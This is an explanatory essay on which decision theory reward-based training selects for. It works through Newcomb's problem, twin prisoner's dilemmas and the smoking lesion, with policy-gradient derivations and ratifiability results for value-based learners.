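# Which decision theory does training on reward select for?

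## Newcomb's problem, the rival decision theories and training on reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by trial and error. The agent acts, the result earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Decision theory studies which option someone should choose, given what they believe and want. In Newcomb-like problems, the outcome depends on something that correlates with the agent's choice but isn't caused by it, such as a prediction of that choice or the choice of an exact copy of the agent. Decision theories that agree in almost all other cases recommend opposite choices in these problems, so one can ask which theory a reward-trained agent ends up following.

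Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separated the question of which decision theory training selects for from the older philosophical question of which theory is correct. An engineer can ask which theory, if any, describes how a given AI design behaves without first settling how a rational agent ought to behave. For standard reinforcement learning, the usual answer is causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects. The argument for that answer draws on the details of both the decision problems and the training algorithms.

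### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Some time earlier, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices predicted what the agent would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the prediction.

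| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But the predictor is usually right, so the top-left and bottom-right cells are the likely outcomes, and of those two, the one with one-boxing pays $999,000 more.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states conditions for Newcomb's problem that most writers leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Once it has filled the boxes, nobody can alter them. The agent gets ample time to think only after that point, because earlier deliberation might have causally influenced the prediction. The agent cares only about the money from this one episode, so it has no reputation to build for a later round. The predictor is equally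 accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal recommends taking both boxes in any version that could be staged today, and counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the twin version the other player is a copy of oneself, and the game happens once. A convenient set of payoffs comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on training a language model in such games:

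| My payoff | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| I defect | 2 | 0 |

To cooperate is to pay one point so that the copy receives two. Let x be 1 if I cooperate and 0 if I defect, and let y be 1 or 0 in the same way for my copy. Then the whole table reduces to

reward = 2y − x.

My own cooperation only ever costs me a point. All the good news is in y, which I do not touch.

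Newcomb's problem has the same shape. Let x be 1 if the agent takes one box and y be 1 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The payoff in thousands of dollars is then 1000y − x + 1. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their predicament and watch, and a like-minded fellow prisoner is a rough replica that is already available. For Lewis, the forecast doesn't have to come before the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no causal influence on it.

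### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, that is, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. Write U for utility and a for an act:

- CDT chooses the act with the highest E[U | do(a)].
- EDT chooses the act with the highest E[U | a].

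E[U | a] is the ordinary conditional expectation, or how well things go on average in the cases where the agent does a. The do(a) in CDT's formula is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, an imagined change from outside that sets the act to a and leaves everything that is not an effect of the act as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second because the coin may well favour heads, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

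Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. EDT works with the probability that the box is full given each choice:

- one-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So EDT takes one box. CDT uses the same probability q that the opaque box is full for both acts, because neither act can change what is in the box. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

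The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents an appealing illustration of the case for CDT. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. An agent who knows this seems to have little reason to do anything else. One-boxers answer that people who reason this way nearly always leave with a thousand dollars, and causal decision theorists reply that the problem pays people for being irrational.

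EDT and CDT can disagree even when the predictor is much less than 90% accurate. Lewis showed that EDT declines the small prize when the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. The threshold is 0.5005 when the prizes are a thousand and a million. In the twin dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, cooperating loses the agent one point and the copy's cooperation gains it two, so r is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.75. If the agent is 90% confident that its copy will match its choice, EDT values cooperation at 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and defection at 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so it cooperates. At 70% confidence, it defects. CDT defects at any level of confidence, because defecting gains one point whatever the copy does.

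### The smoking lesion

Agents who follow EDT get the money in these two problems, but the smoking lesion, a case due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, counts against EDT. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers do. Should someone who enjoys smoking abstain?

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives numbers for a similar case, with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. EDT recommends abstaining, because the expected value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. CDT recommends smoking, because it adds one unit whether or not the person gets cancer.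 If the harmful gene is equally common in a group of EDT followers and a group of CDT followers, both groups get cancer at the same rate, and the EDT followers give up the pleasure of smoking without reducing their risk.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the smoking lesion problem the same payoff table as Newcomb's problem by valuing smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. Yet the agent who does best overall takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the other. The two problems differ in how the hidden fact comes about. If a CDT agent could bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, it would do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same agent would refuse to bind itself to not smoking, since that commitment would have no effect on whether it has the lesion.

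Defenders of EDT have a well-known reply, the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can feel that desire before choosing. Once the agent has taken the desire into account, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so the desire is said to screen off the act from the lesion. The probability of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes, and EDT recommends smoking too. EDT's recommendation therefore depends heavily on what the agent already knows about itself when it chooses. Similarly, if an agent knew its own exact probability of cooperating with a copy, its act would give it no further evidence about the copy, and EDT would recommend defecting, as the note on Kimi points out.

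### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to one-box and smoke by a single rule. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output would lead to the best outcome, wherever the function is run or modelled. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which don't influence each other but must agree on 6288 + 1048 if both work properly. A competent predictor has a model of the agent's function, so the FDT agent weighs "I one-box and the box is probably full" against "I two-box and the box is probably empty". If the predictor is 90% accurate, the agent calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. It also cooperates with its twin, because the twin runs the same function. A lesion doesn't run or model that function,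 so the agent treats its risk of cancer as fixed and smokes.

FDT and EDT disagree again when the agent can see the result of the forecast. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An EDT agent that sees a million dollars in the second box takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, because its choice gives no further evidence of what the box contains. An FDT agent still takes only the second box, because it is choosing how its decision function responds to a full box, and the predictor's forecast depended on that response. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an outside discussion of the theory, confirms that FDT recommends taking one box here.

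| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate, if the copy is a good enough match | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain, unless the tickle defence applies | smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem | two boxes | two boxes | one box |

### Copies and predictions in software

Few people have met a predictor of this kind. Neal argues that ordinary statistics could give a human predictor enough accuracy to set EDT and CDT at odds, but that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. (If such a simulation were conscious, Neal adds, the chooser could not tell whether it was the person or the simulation, and even CDT would then recommend one box, since the choice might be what fills it.)

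That kind of simulation is routine for a program. Anyone with a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it on a prompt in advance to see what it does, or run it a thousand times and count how often it gives each response. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code and weights, and Oesterheld notes that successful software normally exists in many copies. Lewis allowed in 1979 that a replica might be a pattern of bits in a computer.

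Copies of a language model need not act alike, though. Two instances with the same weights and the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but each normally samples its response at random, so one may cooperate while the other defects. Training can also put a model into games with its own copies. According to the note on Kimi, developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on anything that directly mirrors a twin prisoner's dilemma. Similar dynamics may arise in more general multi-agent training, though the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier. Developers can also reward a team for its combined result, as they probably do when they train a model to work with subagents. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, this reinforces mutual cooperation more than one-sided defection.

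### How training on reward works

Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes behaviour more or less likely depending on the reward its result earned. An agent's policy gives the probability of each act in each situation. The sampled act is the one drawn from those probabilities on a particular occasion, so a policy that cooperates 90% of the time still defects on one run in ten, on average. A language model's weights determine its policy. The situation is the prompt, and the sampled act is the whole response, including any reasoning before the answer.

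In most applications, E[R | a] and E[R | do(a)] are equal, where R is the reward. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, show that the conditional probabilities are already causal when the learner could itself carry out the policy that generated the data. For example, when a robot learns from its own attempts to grasp a cup, no hidden common cause links its choice of grip to the cup's position once its observations are taken into account. Newcomb-like problems are unusual in that the environment responds to the policy as well as to the act.

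Value-based methods learn an estimate of how much reward each act brings and then mostly take the act with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best-known of them, stores a number Q(s, a) for each act a in each situation s. After a one-step decision with reward r, it moves that number part of the way towards the result:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r − Q(s, a)),

where α is a small step size. If Q stands at 0.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.55. In longer tasks the target also includes the estimated value of the best act available at the next step; SARSA, a close relative, uses the act that the agent actually takes next. The agent must sometimes try acts with lower estimates, because otherwise it would never find out that an estimate was too low. In 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved that value-based learners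 can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose every act is still the best available given that the environment has already responded to the policy.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and they are the usual choice for language models. Let θ stand for the model's weights and π(a | s) for the probability that they assign to response a after prompt s. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this type, draws a response, records its reward R and changes the weights by

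Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

The last term is the direction of change that most increases the log-probability of the response just drawn. The number b is the baseline, which usually approximates the average reward for that prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. Subtracting b reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, as long as b does not depend on which response was drawn. The average stays the same because probabilities must add up to one, so an equal push on every response cancels out over many draws.

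Two refinements of REINFORCE are common. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far each round of updates moves the policy, and typically uses a separately trained estimate of expected reward as its baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If four attempts at a sum earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Many versions then divide these values by the spread of rewards within the group.

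### What it means to select for a decision theory

None of these formulas mentions predictors, copies or rationality. They take in acts and rewards and return a changed policy, and a decision theory enters only when someone describes the result. There are at least four things such a description might be about:

- What the agent does in training. It may come to two-box, or to defect against its copies, in the environments that supplied the reward.
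- What it does elsewhere. It may or may not make the corresponding choice in a new problem, with different stakes and no reward to follow.
- The procedure that produces its acts. A defecting agent might compare causal effects, or might use EDT and already know its own policy, or might have a bare habit of picking the option that resembles defection.
- The theory it endorses when someone asks. This is its decision-theoretic attitude, which is separate again from its skill at working out what each theory recommends.

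Reward bears directly only on the first of these. For the rest, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that we should generally expect an AI to have cognitive patterns whose resulting behaviour leads training to preserve them. On that principle, a procedure survives if it produces well-rewarded acts, and quite different procedures can produce the same acts. Reward bears even less directly on what a model endorses, since a model can defect in every game it plays and still recommend cooperation in a philosophy discussion. The people who trained Kimi in twin dilemmas expected it to learn to defect there, and ran the experiment to find out whether its stated opinion of CDT would shift as well.

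## What a training update rewards when the payoff depends on the policy

A policy-gradient update compares acts that the agent sampled from a single policy, so it misses any effect that the policy itself has on the environment. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which it has picked. The records will presumably favour careful driving, because the accidents it avoids matter more than the time it adds. But if a company then puts many cars on the road that always drive carefully, people learn that these cars rarely take risks, and cut them off more often. Journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment could not have detected this, because the car had the same reputation on careful days as on aggressive ones.

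### The two parts of the gradient

Take a decision with a single step, and let r(a, π) be the expected reward of act a once the environment has responded to policy π. The policy's average reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a, π),

where the sum runs over the available acts. Changing the weights θ changes J in two ways, because the policy affects both how often the agent takes each act and how much each act pays. By the product rule for derivatives,

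∇J = Σ r(a, π) ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a, π).

The first sum is the gain from moving probability towards acts with higher reward while each act's reward stays fixed. The second is the change in each act's reward as the environment responds to the new policy.

REINFORCE follows only the first sum. It multiplies each sampled act's reward by ∇log π(a), which equals ∇π(a)/π(a). The agent samples act a with probability π(a), so the factors of π(a) cancel in expectation, leaving Σ r(a, π) ∇π(a). Every act in the batch came from the same weights, so the predictor or the copy responded to the same policy throughout. The rewards therefore show which acts did better under that policy, but not how rewards would differ under another one.

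In most reinforcement learning problems the second sum is zero, so leaving it out does no harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey in textbook form, explains that the environment's probabilities drop out of the derivative because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) do not make this assumption in *Performative Policy Gradient*. One of their examples is a bank whose lending policy gradually changes its applicants' credit scores. They prove that the gradient then consists of the classical term plus further terms for the shift in rewards and in transition probabilities. In a one-step problem, those further terms make up the second sum.

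### The slope in Newcomb's problem

Bell and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller stakes. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 if it is full. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor forecasts the policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, so the expected rewards are:

- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 5 + 10p

The agent one-boxes with probability p and two-boxes otherwise, which gives an average reward of

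p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

Average reward has a slope of +5 in p, so the best policy always takes one box. But the update follows the difference between the two acts' payoffs at the current p, which is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5, so it pushes p down as strongly as it should push it up. This difference omits the predictor's response to a change in p. A higher p makes a full box more likely for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, which adds 10 to the slope and gives the true value of −5 + 10 = +5.

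This takes effect quickly in a simple learner whose only adjustable weight is the log-odds of one-boxing. A small change in the weight changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the expected change in the weight per update is −5p(1 − p) times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, about fifty expected updates take p from 0.9 to 0.1, and average reward falls from 9.5 to 5.5. If p is exactly 1, the learner never samples two-boxing, so p stays at 1.

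These figures depend on the predictor forecasting the policy rather than the sampled act. In most philosophical versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor cannot foresee. Reward then depends only on the act, so an ordinary learner would come to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least behave pseudo-randomly while its probabilities remain predictable.

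### The slope in the twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's reward is 2y − x, where x is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and y is the same for its copy. Both cooperate with probability p, and each chooses independently. The agent's expected reward is 2p − 1 if it cooperates and 2p if it defects, which averages to 2p − p = p under the policy. Expected reward therefore rises with p at a slope of +1, and the best policy always cooperates. But the training update follows the difference between the expected rewards of cooperating and defecting, (2p − 1) − 2p = −1, so it lowers p.

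*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives the figures for a policy that cooperates 90% of the time. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for cooperating and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 for defecting, and the policy's average is 0.9. Defecting runs score well above that average and cooperating runs score slightly below it, so training makes defection more likely, even though the average is high only because the policy nearly always cooperates.

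| Slope in p | Difference between the acts | Environment's response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | −1 | +2 | +1 |

### Why the favoured act is the one CDT recommends

The random draw that picks the act has no connection with the contents of the box or with the copy's own draw, once the policy is given. Among all the runs from one policy, those that happened to two-box had a full box just as often as those that happened to one-box. The average reward of the runs that took an act is therefore the reward that the act would bring if something set it from outside:

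E[R | a, π] = E[R | do(a), π].

CDT compares acts by the right-hand side, and the update compares them by the left-hand side. The two comparisons agree, so the update favours the act that CDT recommends.

This conclusion assumes that all the runs share one policy and that each act is drawn from it independently. If the weights differed from run to run, or if two copies used the same random draw, an act could be evidence about the environment's response, and the update might then be in the opposite direction. The conclusion is also only about acts, not the decision theory behind them, since an EDT agent that knew p would choose the same act.

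### Why the baseline does not matter

GRPO measures each run's reward against the average of its group. One commenter on the Kimi note asked whether this makes a group in which everyone cooperates indistinguishable from one in which everyone defects, and it does. If four runs all cooperate, each gets a reward of 1 and the average is 1. If all four defect, each gets 0 and the average is 0. In both cases every run matches the average, so nothing changes. Subtracting the average can therefore seem to discard the information that mutual cooperation earns a higher reward than mutual defection.

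Training on raw reward would not help, though, since the average update would be the same. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard proof, in which the average contribution of a baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response is

Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b ∇Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

Newcomb's problem at p = 0.9 gives a numerical check. One-boxing earns 9 on average, two-boxing earns 14 and the policy as a whole earns 9.5. For the learner with a single weight, ∇log π is 0.1 for one-boxing and −0.9 for two-boxing. Multiplying each act's probability, reward and gradient gives the expected push on the weight:

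| Expected push from | Raw reward | Reward minus 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing runs | 0.9 × 9 × 0.1 = +0.81 | 0.9 × (−0.5) × 0.1 = −0.045 |
| Two-boxing runs | 0.1 × 14 × (−0.9) = −1.26 | 0.1 × 4.5 × (−0.9) = −0.405 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.45 |

With raw reward, every one-boxing run with a full box pushes towards one-boxing, but on average the two-boxing runs more than cancel this. A single step can still go the wrong way. For example, if every run in a small batch happened to cooperate in the twin dilemma, raw reward would make cooperation more likely. The baseline removes that kind of noise.

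A group average includes the reward of the response being compared with it, so the two are not quite independent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that leaving that reward out makes the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Han and Hu show that leaving it in only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. In a group of four, the update is three quarters as large and has the same direction.

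### Why GRPO and PPO agree with REINFORCE

Suppose GRPO is run on a group of four runs in the twin dilemma, with each run scored by its average result against the other three. If three cooperate and one defects, the defector earns 2 from each opponent. Each cooperator earns 1 from two opponents and −1 from the third, an average of 1/3. The group average is 0.75, so GRPO counts the defector as +1.25 and each cooperator as about −0.42. In any mixed group of n runs, a defector's total against the other runs exceeds a cooperator's by n + 1 points, so defectors always score higher.

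Scoring by actual pairs is noisier, because if two cooperators happen to meet each other and two defectors meet each other, that group's update will favour cooperation. The average over all pairings still favours defection. Dividing by the spread of rewards does not reverse this result either, because a run's standing in its group rises with its own reward, and defecting or two-boxing adds to that reward whatever the copy or the predictor does.

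PPO leaves out the environment's response in an especially visible way. It collects data with an old policy and then looks for a new policy that would have done better on the same data. In Newcomb's problem, let the old policy one-box with probability p and the new one with probability q. PPO's estimate for the new policy, with the boxes still filled as they were for the old one, is

q × 10p + (1 − q)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 10p − 5q.

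If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the estimate is 10, half a point more than the old policy earned. Once the predictor adjusts to the new policy, the actual average is 9, half a point less than the old policy earned.

PPO limits the size of each step because its estimate is supposed to be reliable for policies close to the old one. Han and Hu recount the result behind this limit, which is that a gain in the estimate means a gain in real average reward if the new policy is close enough to the old one. In their setting, reward depends only on the prompt and the response. In Newcomb's problem the guarantee fails for steps of any size, because the estimate and the real average slope in opposite directions. PPO also clips, or caps the credit it gives for changing an act's probability. Han and Hu note that clipping can introduce bias, and that a baseline is no longer strictly neutral when the learner limits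 its corrections for using another policy's data. None of these adjustments estimates how the environment responds to the policy, so none supplies the missing +10.

One commenter on the Kimi note argued that PPO produces EDT. The discussion that followed focused on training in which another model assigns the reward based on its own expectations. The commenter accepted that the result is CDT when the reward comes directly from the payoff table.

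### Is a method that lowers average reward broken?

Training in the twin dilemma lowers p, and average reward falls with it. Another commenter on the Kimi note took this as proof that the algorithm is broken. The commenter argued that if a model's average reward is 0.95 before training and 0.001 afterwards, training has failed catastrophically, much as if it had taught the model to pull the worse of two levers.

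The lever comparison is imperfect because rewards in the twin dilemma depend on the policy. REINFORCE has no general tendency to choose the worse of two levers with fixed rewards. In the twin dilemma, defecting has a higher expected reward than cooperating at any given moment, but the expected reward for both falls as the policy defects more often.

Defenders of the algorithm reply that each update improves the policy against the opponent it currently faces. A policy that cooperates with probability p expects 2q − p against an opponent that cooperates with probability q. Suppose training takes p from 0.9 to 0.1:

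| | Against the initial policy | Against the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy (p = 0.9) | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Final policy (p = 0.1) | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The final policy earns 0.8 more than the initial one in either column, and it would do so against any other fixed opponent. But the average payoff in self-play falls from 0.9 to 0.1 because the opponent has changed too.

A chess program can also improve against other opponents without scoring better against itself. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and a player that faces itself scores 50% on average however strong it becomes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero nevertheless overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. Stronger play can even lead to fewer wins in self-play. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*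 (2020), which compared several variants of the rules, reports that more games ended in draws when the program had longer to think.

The commenter answered that chess is zero-sum, so the average reward in self-play cannot fall as it does in the twin dilemma. But it could fall under a different scoring rule. If a win scored +10, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the two players would average 4.5 in a decisive game and 0 in a draw. Average reward would then fall as draws became more common, but few people would conclude that the program was getting worse at chess.

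This reply shows that the algorithm is working as designed, but the design may not suit the purpose. Performance against a fixed opponent is a sensible target for a program that will play outsiders. But a company that runs thousands of copies of one model, and wants them to work together, presumably cares about how well the copies do when they play each other. For that purpose, the objection is sound and standard policy gradients are unsuitable.

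The claim about fixed opponents also relies on defection being the better act against every opponent. In more complex games, a policy can improve against its latest version while getting worse against older ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by keeping earlier versions of a model as occasional opponents. They also trained several open language models with multi-agent GRPO in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In all three games, average reward converged to the level of greedy play. The trained agents could exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily when it ran with little reasoning. These games last several rounds, so an agent that foresaw retaliation would have causal reasons to cooperate. The results are therefore better evidence that standard training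 treats other learners as fixed than that it favours CDT in one-shot problems.

An algorithm can follow both parts of the gradient if it knows how the environment responds to the policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods for such environments held the environment fixed during each round of optimisation, and so aimed at a stable policy that fell short of the best one. Basu and colleagues built an algorithm that includes the gradient terms for the environment's response. In a simulated grid world, its average return rose from about 0 to about 18 over 1,000 iterations, while one of the older methods stayed near 0. Their algorithm needs to know how rewards and transitions change with the policy's parameters, which ordinary training does not measure.

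In the twin dilemma, a trainer can get the same effect more easily by giving each player the sum of both rewards, a variant that Piche and colleagues also define. The rewards, 2y − x and 2x − y, add up to x + y. Cooperating then raises a player's reward by one point whatever the copy does, so the update becomes +1, equal to the true slope.

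## Which policies value-based learning can settle on

In Newcomb's problem, a policy gradient moves an agent towards two-boxing as long as the agent still samples both acts, because the update leaves out the predictor's response to the policy. Bell and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, value-based learners such as Q-learning can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which in Newcomb's problem means always taking both boxes. But some learners never settle, and a learner that stops exploring can keep taking one box forever.

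### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of acts, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The probabilities and rewards depend only on the states and the act, whereas in a Newcomblike decision process they can also depend directly on the agent's policy.

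This is more general than a game between rational players, because the environment may respond to the policy in any way. Human drivers, for example, may misjudge small risks of a crash when they react to a cautious self-driving car. But most of the results assume that the process is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the probabilities and rewards only slightly. Bell and colleagues think this is often realistic. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's action probabilities by running the code many times, and the average result changes smoothly with the policy.

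Let q(a | s, π) be the true expected return from taking act a in state s and then following policy π, in the environment that π produces. This value is defined even for acts that π never takes. In Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, for example, if π always takes one box, then one-boxing has a value of 10 and two-boxing has a value of 15, although an agent following π never collects the 15.

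### Strongly ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it takes only acts with the highest true value under that same policy. The main theorem concerns learners that meet two conditions:

- The learner is greedy in the limit. The probability that it takes an act with an estimate clearly below the highest one falls to zero.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges to some π, its estimates converge to the true values under π.

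If the policy of such a learner converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often.

To prove this, suppose that the limiting policy sometimes takes an act that is worth δ less than the best one. Since the estimates become accurate, the worse act's estimated value is eventually at least δ/2 below the best act's. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes the worse act with a probability that falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption. In Newcomb's problem, this rules out every policy that sometimes takes one box, because two-boxing is worth 5 more whatever the policy.

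The second condition holds for Q-learning, SARSA and its variant Expected SARSA if the process is continuous and the learner is tabular, meaning it stores a separate number for each act in each state. The learner must also try every act in every state infinitely often, though it may explore less often over time. Its step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the learner can overcome any initial error, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that noise averages out.

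### Three examples

Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, shows that a strongly ratifiable policy can also be the best one. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city it has predicted he will choose. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death picks each city with the same probability as the man does. If the man stays with probability d, staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing 10d. Fleeing is better when d is above 1/2 and staying is better when d is below it, so only an even mix is ratifiable. His average reward is 20d(1 − d), which is also highest at d = 1/2. The only best policy here is therefore a random one, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not randomise.

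A coordination game has several ratifiable policies. Two players each choose a or b. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. When the other player draws its act from the same policy, and that policy chooses a with probability p, choosing a is worth 2p and choosing b is worth 1 − p. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable. The two acts are worth the same when p is 1/3, so that mix is ratifiable too.

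| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always take both boxes (earns 5) | always take one box (earns 10) |
| Death in Damascus | stay half the time (earns 5) | the same |
| Coordination game | always a (earns 2); always b (earns 1); a one third of the time (earns 2/3) | always a |

The theorem does not predict which of the three policies a learner in the coordination game will reach. If p starts a little above 1/3, choosing a gives a higher expected reward and p tends to rise. If p starts a little below 1/3, it tends to fall, and the learner can get stuck on b even though both copies would prefer a.

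### One-boxing by learners that stop exploring

A learner that eventually stops trying some acts may keep inaccurate estimates of their value. Bell and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for this case, requiring accurate estimates only for acts that the learner takes infinitely often. Any policy the learner converges to must then be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts the policy takes in a given state have equal true value, though acts it never takes may be better.

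Every policy that always takes the same act in a given state meets this condition, because it takes no other act whose value would have to match. Always one-boxing is therefore weakly ratifiable. Suppose a learner tries two-boxing while it usually two-boxes, and records a value of about 5. Later it goes through a period of one-boxing and records a value near 10. If it then stops exploring, it will one-box forever, because it never finds out that two-boxing would now pay 15. Always staying in Damascus is also weakly ratifiable, even though Death is there every time.

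Some best policies fail even this weaker test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes the first of two acts with probability p. The second act gives a reward of −100(p − 1/2)², and the first always gives 1 more. The best policy sets p to 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average, because both rewards fall steeply as p moves away from 1/2. But a learner that still takes both acts learns that the first gives more reward. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take the first act every time, which earns −24.

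A policy gradient has similar resting points. In a one-step problem where each act has its own weight, the expected update is zero exactly when all the acts the policy takes yield the same expected reward. But consistent one-boxing is not a stable resting point, since any remaining chance of two-boxing tends to grow.

### Why a ratifiable policy exists

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Holding the environment fixed as it responds to a policy π leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, whose optimal policies are the best replies to π. Every policy has at least one best reply, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. If a sequence of policies converges, and a sequence of best replies to them also converges, then the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the policies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then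 guarantees that some policy is a best reply to itself, and such a policy is strongly ratifiable.

A ratifiable policy may not exist if Death's response to the man's policy is discontinuous. Suppose Death went to Damascus whenever the man's probability of staying there was at least one half, and otherwise went to Aleppo. If the man's probability of staying were at least one half, he would do better to flee for certain, and if it were lower, he would do better to stay for certain.

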